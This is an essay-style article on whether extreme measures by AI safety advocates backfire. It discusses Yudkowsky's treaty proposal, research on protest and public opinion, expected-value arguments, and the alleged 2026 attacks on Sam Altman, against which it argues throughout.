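# Backfire risks of extreme measures for the AI safety cause

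## Extreme measures, backfire and the argument from astronomical stakes

The AI safety cause is a loose set of researchers, organisations and activists who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every mental task. Many of them think that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that an uncontrolled one could kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. Much of their work is conventional, such as technical research, advice to governments and campaigns for safety rules. Some also propose or take extreme measures, which are demands or actions against AI development far outside what most of the public or most policymakers accept at the time.

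Critics, many of them inside the cause, warn that such measures backfire by making the intended outcome less likely. A drastic step might discredit moderates, tie the issue to one political party, speed up AI development or push it into secrecy, or give governments a reason to crack down. Defenders reply that radicals make moderate proposals look reasonable and so widen the range of policies that politicians can back. The same step can have both effects, and it backfires on balance only if it harms its own aim more than it helps.

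### Why some find ordinary politics too slow

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He regards everything short of a binding global shutdown as inadequate. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, this includes work many of his colleagues value, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying their inner workings.

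He sets out his reasons in the April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Engineers make an AI model by writing a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want. They do not design its parts, and they cannot read what the numbers mean. Methods of control that work on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and if they fail on a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to try again. Ordinary regulation improves by learning from accidents, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that this method is useless where the first failure is final.

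Yudkowsky also thinks that partial success in stopping AI research is worth very little. Closing one coal-fired power station still reduces carbon dioxide emissions, but on his account, if campaigners stopped 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, slightly later. He also thinks it would not help to close the data centres in one country if another kept its own running, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly to Californians as one built in California.

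This argument depends on the premise that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be lethal. A review of the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, on the legal-affairs site Lawfare called this premise "unproven" and dependent on three open questions. Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20% for the risk of existential catastrophe from all sources this century "fairly typical", and said they depend heavily on subjective judgement. Someone who puts the danger from AI at a few per cent can still want strong laws, but has much less reason to dismiss slower ways of getting them.

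### Demands and tactics

It helps to place measures on two separate scales, one for what people ask for and one for how they press for it.

The mildest demands are disclosure rules, which would make frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable models) publish their safety tests or report accidents. A pause would halt the development of more capable AI for a set time or until set conditions are met. A ban on superintelligence goes further, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for one to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

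The most extreme proposal is a treaty that states would enforce with weapons. MIRI has drafted such a treaty, with fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I bars signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. They need not enforce the ban against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky says that in practice states would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

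The treaty's military provisions are in Article XII, "Protective Actions". The notes in the full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), give narrowly targeted airstrikes as an example and describe them as a last resort after all diplomacy has failed. Under the text of the article on the website If Anyone Builds It, a state that acts must say in advance what would make it stop, and must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the chips involved have been surrendered or destroyed. Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression.

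Some supporters of a treaty doubt that it needs this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to all the racers that, once leaders grasp the danger, the prospect of conflict may be "enforcement enough". If that is right, the most alarming demand is also unnecessary, and making it does political damage for no benefit. MIRI's drafters disagree because they want the deterrent to work even on leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them and so would not be restrained by shared fear.

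The scale of tactics starts with lobbying. Yudkowsky recounts telling the proponents of a national ban on new data centres that an AI could kill Americans as easily from abroad. They later added a limit on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks he may have influenced that change. Next comes lawful protest, such as marches and pickets, and then civil disobedience, which means openly breaking the law without violence. For example, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied the Washington office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for two hours in August 2026. Sabotage, which is deliberate damage to property or equipment, comes next, followed by attacks on people.

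AI safety advocates have already had to answer for an alleged attack of that last kind. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document that urged the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The executive was Sam Altman of OpenAI. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) also reported a charge of attempted murder and quoted the accused's writing on "our impending extinction". These remain allegations. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing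 Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that, at a court appearance in July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and that new details of the man's mental health emerged the same day.

How drastic a policy someone wants does not determine how drastic their tactics are. Yudkowsky asks for nearly the most drastic policy anyone has proposed, and he promotes it with essays and a draft treaty. Someone else could chain themselves to a door to demand a modest reporting rule. Opinion also changes over time and differs between groups. A ban may look outlandish to legislators but sensible to many voters, and Yudkowsky believes surveys already show that most people dislike the idea of superintelligence. So "extreme" describes how far a measure is from what a particular audience accepts at a particular time, not whether the measure is wise.

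### Lawful force and private violence

Opponents of the treaty often conflate force used by states with violence by individuals. They argue that anyone who would bomb a data centre to save the world has no grounds for condemning a man with a petrol bomb. Most of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* responds to this argument.

Yudkowsky admits that laws rely on force, but he argues that what matters to the people living under them is how that force is used. In a well-run state, it comes from a few known sources, under rules that even a slow learner can follow, and anyone who follows the rules can avoid it. He wants the force behind an AI treaty to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A threat to destroy an illegal data centre succeeds if nobody builds one and nobody fires. By contrast, the victim of a private attacker cannot learn the rules in advance, and other people cannot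 tell whether they are next.

He then argues that private violence would not work even for someone with no moral scruples. If the head of Google DeepMind changed his mind and tried to close it, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, rival companies would buy the chips. If the researcher about to find the next piece of the puzzle died, someone else would find a different piece a few months later. Stopping superintelligence would require force applied reliably everywhere, which only states acting together can supply. He compares private violence to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

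One reader who replied to the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no argument for equating it with the state, since states can be capricious and the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the Crown was breaking. Another thought the puppy analogy was poor, because an attacker probably believes that the target is helping to cause the danger and that fear will change how executives behave. Replaceability is a fair answer to an attacker who hopes to remove one man. If the attacker hopes to frighten many people, the reply has to be that fear would need to reach every laboratory in every country.

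Yudkowsky concedes that less research would mean slightly more time, but he treats that time as nearly worthless. Someone who expects safety research to use it well would see some gain from obstruction. The claim that violence achieves nothing is not enough to answer that person, so the case against violence then depends on Yudkowsky's other claim, that violence damages the cause. He argues that it frightens people, loses the movement public sympathy and gives its opponents something to use against it. He notes that some supporters of faster AI development seem to taunt activists towards violence, which suggests they do not expect it to hurt them.

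The treaty itself could still backfire, even though enforcing a law differs from vigilantism. Yudkowsky complains that opponents turned the airstrike sentence in his 2023 essay for TIME magazine into a call for "bombing datacenters", words he never used. He was blunt because a deterrent works only if the other side understands it, and he thinks wars have begun because a leader took soft diplomatic language for weakness. But blunt wording is the easiest to reduce to a slogan at home. Enforcing the treaty also risks nuclear retaliation. If diplomacy failed, Yudkowsky would have the great powers destroy an unmonitored North Korean data centre with conventional weapons, and he thinks, though he is not certain, that North Korea would not respond with a nuclear strike.

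### What counts as backfire

People who call a protest counterproductive can mean quite different things. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) distinguishes these meanings in the case of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that disrupted traffic, museums and sporting events between 2022 and 2025 to stop new oil and gas licences. Its two-by-two grid separates public opinion from public policy, and effects on the movement's demand from effects on the movement itself. The four resulting questions apply to AI with little change, but AI needs a fifth.

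| What may suffer | The question for Just Stop Oil | The question for a measure against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for the demand | Did it turn the public against net zero policies? | Does it turn the public against regulating, pausing or banning advanced AI? |
| Public support for the movement | Did it turn the public against climate activism? | Does it turn the public against AI safety groups and researchers? |
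| Policy on the demand | Did it harm the UK's net zero policy? | Does it lead governments to weaken, delay or drop AI rules? |
| The movement's freedom to act | Did it increase repression of protest? | Does it bring surveillance, prosecution or new restrictions on critics of AI? |
| The conduct of developers and states | (not asked) | Does it lead them to race, hide their work or put it under military control? |

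These questions are worth asking separately because their answers can differ. The public may loathe a group and still support its demands. Berglund and colleagues concluded that Just Stop Oil had not harmed support for its demand, but they were less sure whether it had harmed the movement.

The added question is needed because the danger from AI depends so heavily on how a few organisations behave. An oil company that resents protesters still sells the same oil, with the same effect on the climate. But a frontier developer that expects a ban in two years can shorten its safety tests to finish before it takes effect, or move the work somewhere inspectors cannot go. Either response raises the risk, even if opinion polls have improved. Public support matters to the cause only as a means, so a fall in a group's approval is a backfire only to the extent that it eventually makes catastrophe more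 likely, and some falls have no such effect.

A measure that achieves nothing has failed but has not backfired, though evidence of failure is often mistaken for evidence of harm. Saying that a measure backfired is a claim about what it caused, not about who is to blame. If a government uses a peaceful sit-in as its excuse for a harsh protest law, the sit-in may have backfired even though, as Berglund and colleagues insist, the government is responsible for the law.

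### The argument from astronomical stakes

Someone who sees these dangers might still press on because so much seems to be at stake that the usual objections look petty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves briefly states the argument: the possible catastrophes are so vast that reducing their probability "by even a tiny amount" could have very high expected value. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the best-known full version, which runs roughly as follows.

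1. Lives usually have positive value, and the value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. It makes no difference when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists. A good life in a million years counts as much as a good life now.
3. The future could hold an enormous number of lives. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, that makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Allowing for settlement of space, or for minds that run on computers, gives far larger figures.
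4. Extinction would destroy all of this. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger gap between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second ends history.
5. The right way to compare actions is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of an outcome by the change in its probability.

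Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point lowers its probability by 10^-8. Multiplied by 10^16 lives, that reduction is worth 10^8, or a hundred million, lives. Money, reputations and prison terms hardly matter by comparison. This astronomical stakes argument therefore seems to justify almost any measure with some chance of helping.

Bostrom does not draw that conclusion. He offers the aim of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, not "a principle of absolute validity", and acknowledges unsolved problems about very small probabilities. Every premise also has critics. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists some who see no value in creating extra happy people, some who are averse to risk or refuse to let tiny probabilities govern their choices, and some who give more weight to rights or to present duties.

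His own objection is to the arithmetic. Existential risk recurs every century, so averting a disaster today does not secure the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk in each of ten million centuries would have to stay below about two in a million. Many who make the argument put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so the reduction Bostrom calls "tiny" would require an enormous cut in the risk per century. In a related model on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, a constant risk of 20% per century caps the value of cutting this century's risk at five times the value of a single century, which is large but hardly astronomical. The model also gives less value to averting a disaster now if the risk is expected to stay high, because the future being saved is then shorter. This weakens the argument for pessimists.

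Another worry is that the argument might be used to excuse atrocities. In *The Hinge of History*, Peter Singer recalls that Marx never imagined the terror that a regime would carry out in his name, though Singer does not accuse the argument's present advocates of condoning such acts. He recommends reducing extinction risk by means that also benefit people alive now and in the near future.

### Why large stakes do not outweigh backfire

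Suppose, though, that the argument is sound in every premise. It still cannot dispose of backfire in the way it disposes of ordinary costs. Write V for the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Let a measure have a chance p of cutting the probability of that catastrophe by g, and a chance q of raising it by b. Let C stand for its ordinary costs, such as money, inconvenience and time in jail. The expected value of the measure is then

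V × (p × g − q × b) − C.

The astronomical stakes argument is right that C becomes negligible as V grows. But V multiplies the backfire as well as the gain, so it doesn't affect whether the bracket is positive or negative. That depends on the four numbers inside the bracket.

Suppose a measure has a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point, an expected gain of 0.1 points, and a 50% chance of adding 0.5 points, an expected loss of 0.25. On balance it raises the risk by 0.15 points. If V is only the eight billion or so people now alive, that amounts to 12 million expected deaths. If V is Bostrom's 10^16 lives, it amounts to 15 trillion. When a measure raises the risk on balance, larger stakes increase its expected harm. With the other figures fixed, this measure breaks even at a 20% chance of backfire, since 20% of 0.5 points is 0.1 points. These numbers are illustrative, and it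 is doubtful that anyone could estimate the real ones well.

Bostrom's paper itself provides grounds for this objection. He argues that even for an act as good as saving a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit. By the same reasoning, activism should be judged mainly by its side effects. He also warns that when imperfect institutions try to guard against future dangers, their efforts "can easily backfire". Speculative talk of danger could serve as a pretext for aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk overall.

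The size of V does matter when the gain and the backfire are of different kinds. An attack or a blockade might gain a year's delay without changing the chance of catastrophe. A year of life for eight billion people equals about 80 million hundred-year lives. But if the future holds 10^16 lives, raising the risk of losing it by about one millionth of a percentage point would cancel that gain. So people who believe in astronomical stakes ought to be more reluctant than others to accept a small chance of wrecking a treaty in exchange for a little time.

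Believing that catastrophe is almost certain supports extreme measures better than large stakes do, because backfire can only remove whatever chance of survival is left. If catastrophe is already 99.9% certain, backfire can add at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. In the example, a 50% chance of that raises the expected risk by 0.05 points, which is less than the expected gain of 0.1 points, so the measure reduces risk overall. This is the "we have nothing to lose" argument, and its arithmetic is correct. But anyone who relies on it has to believe both that humanity is almost certainly doomed and that their own act has a one in ten chance of raising the probability of survival elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

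## How extreme acts discredit the wider cause

An extreme act can hurt people who took no part in it. Journalists cover it because it is dramatic, and many readers first learn of the cause from their reports. Readers who think the act was wrong stop seeing the activists as people like themselves. They then withdraw support from the group, sometimes from its demand as well, and sometimes from anyone who seems to be on the same side. Psychologists have tested the middle steps of this process in experiments, and the political scientist Omar Wasow has traced it from protests to voting in 1960s America. It is harder to say how far the damage spreads beyond the activists, which matters most for AI safety researchers who take no part in protests.

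### Why observers turn away

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran the best-known experiments, reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They counted a protest as extreme if people perceived it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a highway qualifies as well as vandalism. Their six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Dolan's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren’t The Same* describes the basic design. Each participant read an article or watched a video about either a moderate or an extreme protest, then reported how much they identified with the movement and supported it. Because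 the cause was the same in both versions, the researchers could attribute a difference in support to the tactics.

Across the six experiments, people supported the movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. The movements ranged from animal rights and Black Lives Matter to opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump, and people's earlier views on the issue made little difference. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals of demonstrators who held up cars taking Trump supporters to a campaign event. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

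The last three experiments examined why support fell. Participants judged the extreme acts immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists, identified with them less and so supported them less. This sequence is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers controlled which protest each person read about but not who found it immoral. They inferred the order of the steps from a statistical model of people's answers.

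The dilemma in the title is that the acts that put people off are also effective at attracting attention and pressuring institutions. Activists may not notice that these acts put people off. In a pilot study, all but seven of 121 activists were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and they tended to believe that it would increase popular support. Faunalytics adds that those who were surest it would raise awareness did not expect it to win converts, which suggests that some saw the trade-off and accepted it.

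In *Does Violent Protest Backfire* (2018), Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson gave 800 people a scenario based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. Stanford News (2018) reported that violence by the anti-racists made them look unreasonable, so participants identified with them less and in some cases supported the white nationalists more. Violence by the white nationalists did not change participants' views, because participants already thought them extremely unreasonable. A group with a good reputation therefore has more to lose from violence. Much of the AI safety cause's influence comes from its reputation for expertise, so violence would damage it more than it would a movement that officials already dismiss.

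### How far the experiments can be trusted

James Ozden, in a critique headed *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objected that everyone in these experiments learns about a protest, whether moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about the moderate one. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 readers and wins over one in a hundred, while a blockade reaches a million and wins over one in a thousand. The march gains 100 supporters and the blockade 1,000. The objection is a good one if the average reader becomes slightly more sympathetic. But if the blockade puts off one reader in a thousand, the movement loses 1,000 supporters. News of an attack on a family home seems unlikely to win people over on average, so wider publicity probably makes violence more damaging to the movement.

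A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which the critical review *Do protests work* praises, pooled laboratory experiments on violent and nonviolent protest. Reading about nonviolent protest raised favourability towards the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Reading about violent protest changed it by -0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. On those figures, violent protest fails to win the support that peaceful protest would have won, but does not clearly leave the cause worse off than before.

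Extreme protests can reduce support for activists without damaging their cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes 2025 experiments in which participants felt less connected to extreme climate protesters and supported them less. Yet in the second experiment, the extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than the moderate protests did. Damage to the cause can also fade. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* reports that after protests at the Grand National, a British horse race, public attitudes towards animals worsened at first but improved within six months.

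Laboratory studies tend to find more harm than studies of real campaigns. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is partly because experiments capture a first reaction to an unfamiliar and often fictional group, whereas the public gets used to a real one. They used a language model to rate the attitudes of 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments towards Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches. They then compared these ratings with the amount of coverage given to Last Generation, a group known for blocking traffic. When Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable to Fridays for Future, but the articles and the comments on left-leaning sites became more favourable. They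 did not find the same pattern over longer periods. The short-term loss came from an already hostile audience, since 88% of comments on right-leaning sites were unfavourable to Fridays for Future.

AI safety may be closer to laboratory conditions than German climate politics is, because many people have never heard of any AI safety group, and some of them will first hear of one in a report about a crime. Germans, by contrast, had years to form a view of Fridays for Future.

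### Protest, headlines and votes in the 1960s

Almost no voters see a protest in person, so its effect on them depends heavily on how journalists cover it. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) argues that even a small, stigmatised group can get front-page coverage, but that its tactics help determine whether the coverage focuses on rights or disorder. When police attacked peaceful protesters, the protesters got extensive and sympathetic coverage. Civil rights leaders counted on this when they chose Birmingham and Selma, where they expected the police chiefs to lose their tempers. When protesters used violence, Wasow expected reporters to focus on disorder even if the police were violent too.

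Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers between 1960 and 1972 and compared them with records of protests, opinion polls and speeches in Congress. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963, as peaceful protest grew. Concern about what Wasow calls social control, mainly crime and riots, stayed below 10% until the mid-to-late 1960s and reached about 41% in August 1967. Headlines about riots rose and fell with violent protest. From 1964 to 1967, members of Congress talked more about riots after each surge of violence, which makes it less likely that politicians had created the alarm.

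He then looked at presidential elections from 1964 to 1972, using the Democratic vote share as a rough measure of support for black interests. He counted a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In counties that were at least 90% white, exposure to peaceful protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while exposure to violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

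Counties near riots might have been turning against the Democrats anyway. To account for this, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people indoors, but a wet week in April should not by itself change how anyone votes in November. If places that stayed dry had more violence and later gave the Democrats fewer votes, the violence is the likely reason. Wasow estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no detectable relation to the vote.

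Simpler comparisons for the same month give a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The estimates all show a loss, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four. Wasow used a figure near the low end, 1.96 points, to simulate the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

The evidence on that kind of unrest is mixed. Wasow himself cites research by Enos, Kaufman and Sands, who found that violent protest in Los Angeles moved some voters towards liberal positions on education measures, and other work that linked unrest to higher welfare spending. Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the 1960s findings to the present, because racial politics has changed and the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. The findings are even harder to apply to AI. One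 of Wasow's two datasets counted an event as a violent protest only if at least 30 people took part, whereas one man with a petrol bomb frightens AI executives but gives most voters little reason to fear for their own streets. The study's findings about newspapers are the most likely to carry over, since an attack on an AI company gives reporters a story about dangerous activists instead of dangerous AI.

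### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Whether people blame researchers and policy advisers for what activists do depends partly on whether outsiders can tell the groups apart. In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that they could not. He had in mind the protest group PauseAI and the publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, not violence, and he thought that even a lawful popular movement would probably do the cause more harm than good.

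Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, as researchers have found in other movements, but only if the public sees the moderates as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups could manage this, because the same donors would probably fund both the movement and the policy organisations, and people move between them. He gives the example of MATS, a programme for training AI safety researchers that had begun to steer young talent into movement-building. Few people outside a small expert audience can tell one organisation from another, so the most visible group would shape what everyone else thinks "AI safety" means. He points to the damage the field suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud, even though most of the public hardly noticed the connection.

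Leicht also worries that organisers would make real public concern look fake. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He credits this largely to popular opposition, voiced by politicians such as Senator Marsha Blackburn and by the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Legislators believed the anger was spontaneous, and supporters of the ban had no good answer to it. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have said the donors had bought the opposition. Officials in the Trump administration were already tracking AI safety money, he writes, and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders.

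A movement would also give opponents of regulation "ammunition" against think tanks that had nothing to do with it. Mass campaigns need simple slogans and awkward allies, and some of their members will say foolish things.

Leicht also thinks the movement would be hard to keep useful. Sensible AI policy changes as the technology does. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have become unworkable by 2025, yet followers tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can cite death counts when they move from seat belts to speed limits, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction. Without a clear measure of success, the movement could drift towards whichever issues attracted the most members, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Leicht would prefer several small groups modelled on Encode, a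 youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, with each group speaking for particular people with a particular grievance.

If officials already dismiss people because of who funds them, building a movement does less new damage than Leicht suggests. The small groups he favours also need money. They appeal to him partly because outsiders would not recognise them mainly as AI safety organisations, but if the same donors paid for them, a journalist who found out would have a stronger story about manufactured opinion than any openly named AI safety movement could provide.

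### What movement-builders reply

Some supporters told Leicht that politicians respond to votes, whatever brought the voters out. He answered that 5,000 organised votes matter to a legislator only as a sign of a much larger mood, and that organising them destroys their value as a sign. His answer is persuasive about a sudden wave of phone calls to an office, but less so about elections, where voters who have changed their minds count the same as any others.

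Others argue, in Leicht's summary, that quiet work with officials is no longer useful because industry lobbying and a hostile administration have left it with few results. They see a choice between a risky movement and a strategy that is already failing. Leicht disagrees that the strategy is failing. He thinks the public already supports regulation and expert advice still has influence, so he sees more to lose.

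Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation from the international PauseAI, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that her group vets volunteers and controls its messages closely to avoid association with extreme views. It also refuses to break the law. She expects the public to learn the difference between groups as AI becomes a bigger political issue, making it "not so easy to paint" them all "with one brush". If she is right, the confusion Leicht fears will be limited to the early years, but it could still harm the cause if governments make the main decisions in that period.

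Another reply is that an open movement keeps some frightened people away from violence. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of the more confrontational group Stop AI, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. He thinks that ignoring people's fears about AI could push a few of them to violence too. A group that takes in angry people may prevent attacks, but it also becomes associated with the few who carry one out.

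### The threat of November 2025

The two founders of Stop AI had taken part in PauseAI, but Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law nonviolently. They started Stop AI in 2024. The group held protests against OpenAI, and in November 2025 a member of its legal defence team handed Altman a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

That same month, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

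No attack followed, but the episode shows how little a group's stated principles can protect its reputation. PauseAI had expelled the man over civil disobedience, and the group he co-founded was committed to nonviolence. Reporters could still accurately describe him as a co-founder of Stop AI and a former participant in PauseAI.

### The firebombing and the case against the suspect

The man accused of the firebombing at Altman's home on 10 April 2026 had a much weaker connection to either group. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that the device set an outside gate alight at about 4 a.m. and nobody was hurt. According to the authorities, the document he was carrying said that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example".

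PauseAI said he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and never had a role in the group. He had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". A post from 3 December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

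At his first court appearance on 14 April, a judge called him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that his public defender described the case as "a property crime at best". In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Rodriguez reported for Newsday. By July his lawyer was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco reported that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment, but that the defence was not seeking it for now. The court scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

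The claim of psychosis is relevant to blame but does not settle it. If it is true, his illness may have centered on AI without his fear of AI being the main cause of the violence. He might have fixed on another target had he never read about extinction. But the warnings may also have led him to choose a target and believe he had limited time to act.

### Who took the blame

The groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that day that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate about AI. His institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development and gave PauseAI its name, and Goldman reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. Leicht had warned about this kind of link, which lets a critic connect a Discord server where the suspect posted to an institute that lobbies governments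 in only two steps.

Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it might deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but he also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". By mentioning rhetoric together with tactics, he implied that people who only talk have some responsibility for what others do.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that when prominent figures such as Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is close, nobody should be surprised if a listener does something extreme. She thought apocalyptic talk could radicalise young, anxious people even without a call for violence. She also said the November lockdown had been a warning sign, and asked how long those "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence,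 but said Elmore raises "the stakes about doom".

Lubrano disagreed, saying that it was easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. Weiss-Blatt's claim is hard to test with one suspect, particularly one whose lawyer says he was psychotic. Very many people have heard that AI might kill everyone and have attacked nobody. Still, if a warning reaches millions and only a tiny proportion react dangerously, that would be several people. This is a reason to choose words carefully and to watch for members who ask about violence, as Stop AI did, but not much of a reason to keep quiet about a danger that may be real.

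The accusation may affect the cause's reputation whether or not it is fair. Fortune called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline for Lozano and Oyekanmi's report. Weiss-Blatt also called Yudkowsky and others like him "doomers", so a reader could see the same label applied to a man accused of attempted murder and to a writer who argues at length against violence. Two days after Lozano and Oyekanmi's report, Fortune described PauseAI and Stop AI in another headline as "anti-AI groups facing questions" after the attack. The article carefully reported their denials and Lubrano's distinction, but many people read only headlines.

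When the attack happened, Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking her about the suspect instead. Wasow's study describes the same shift in attention on a much larger scale.

### Separating the motives

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, grouped several incidents together as signs of rising hostility to AI, though as far as anyone knows they had different causes. Earlier in April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre project, and left a note saying "no data centers". Opponents of data centres commonly object to their demand for electricity and water, and nothing in the note suggests that the gunman feared superintelligence.

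Two days after the firebombing, two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Police caught them, but it was unclear whether they had meant to target him. Counting this as a second attack by opponents of AI would be guessing at the motive. Of the two shootings and the firebombing, only the firebombing has a reported connection to fear of extinction.

Local anger about data centres also has political outlets of its own. In a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis, voters removed every town council incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data centre. AI safety groups are no more responsible for the shots in Indianapolis than they are for that vote. Newspaper readers may still associate the groups with both, and a campaign that tries to recruit opponents of data centres makes that association easier.

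### Whether support fell

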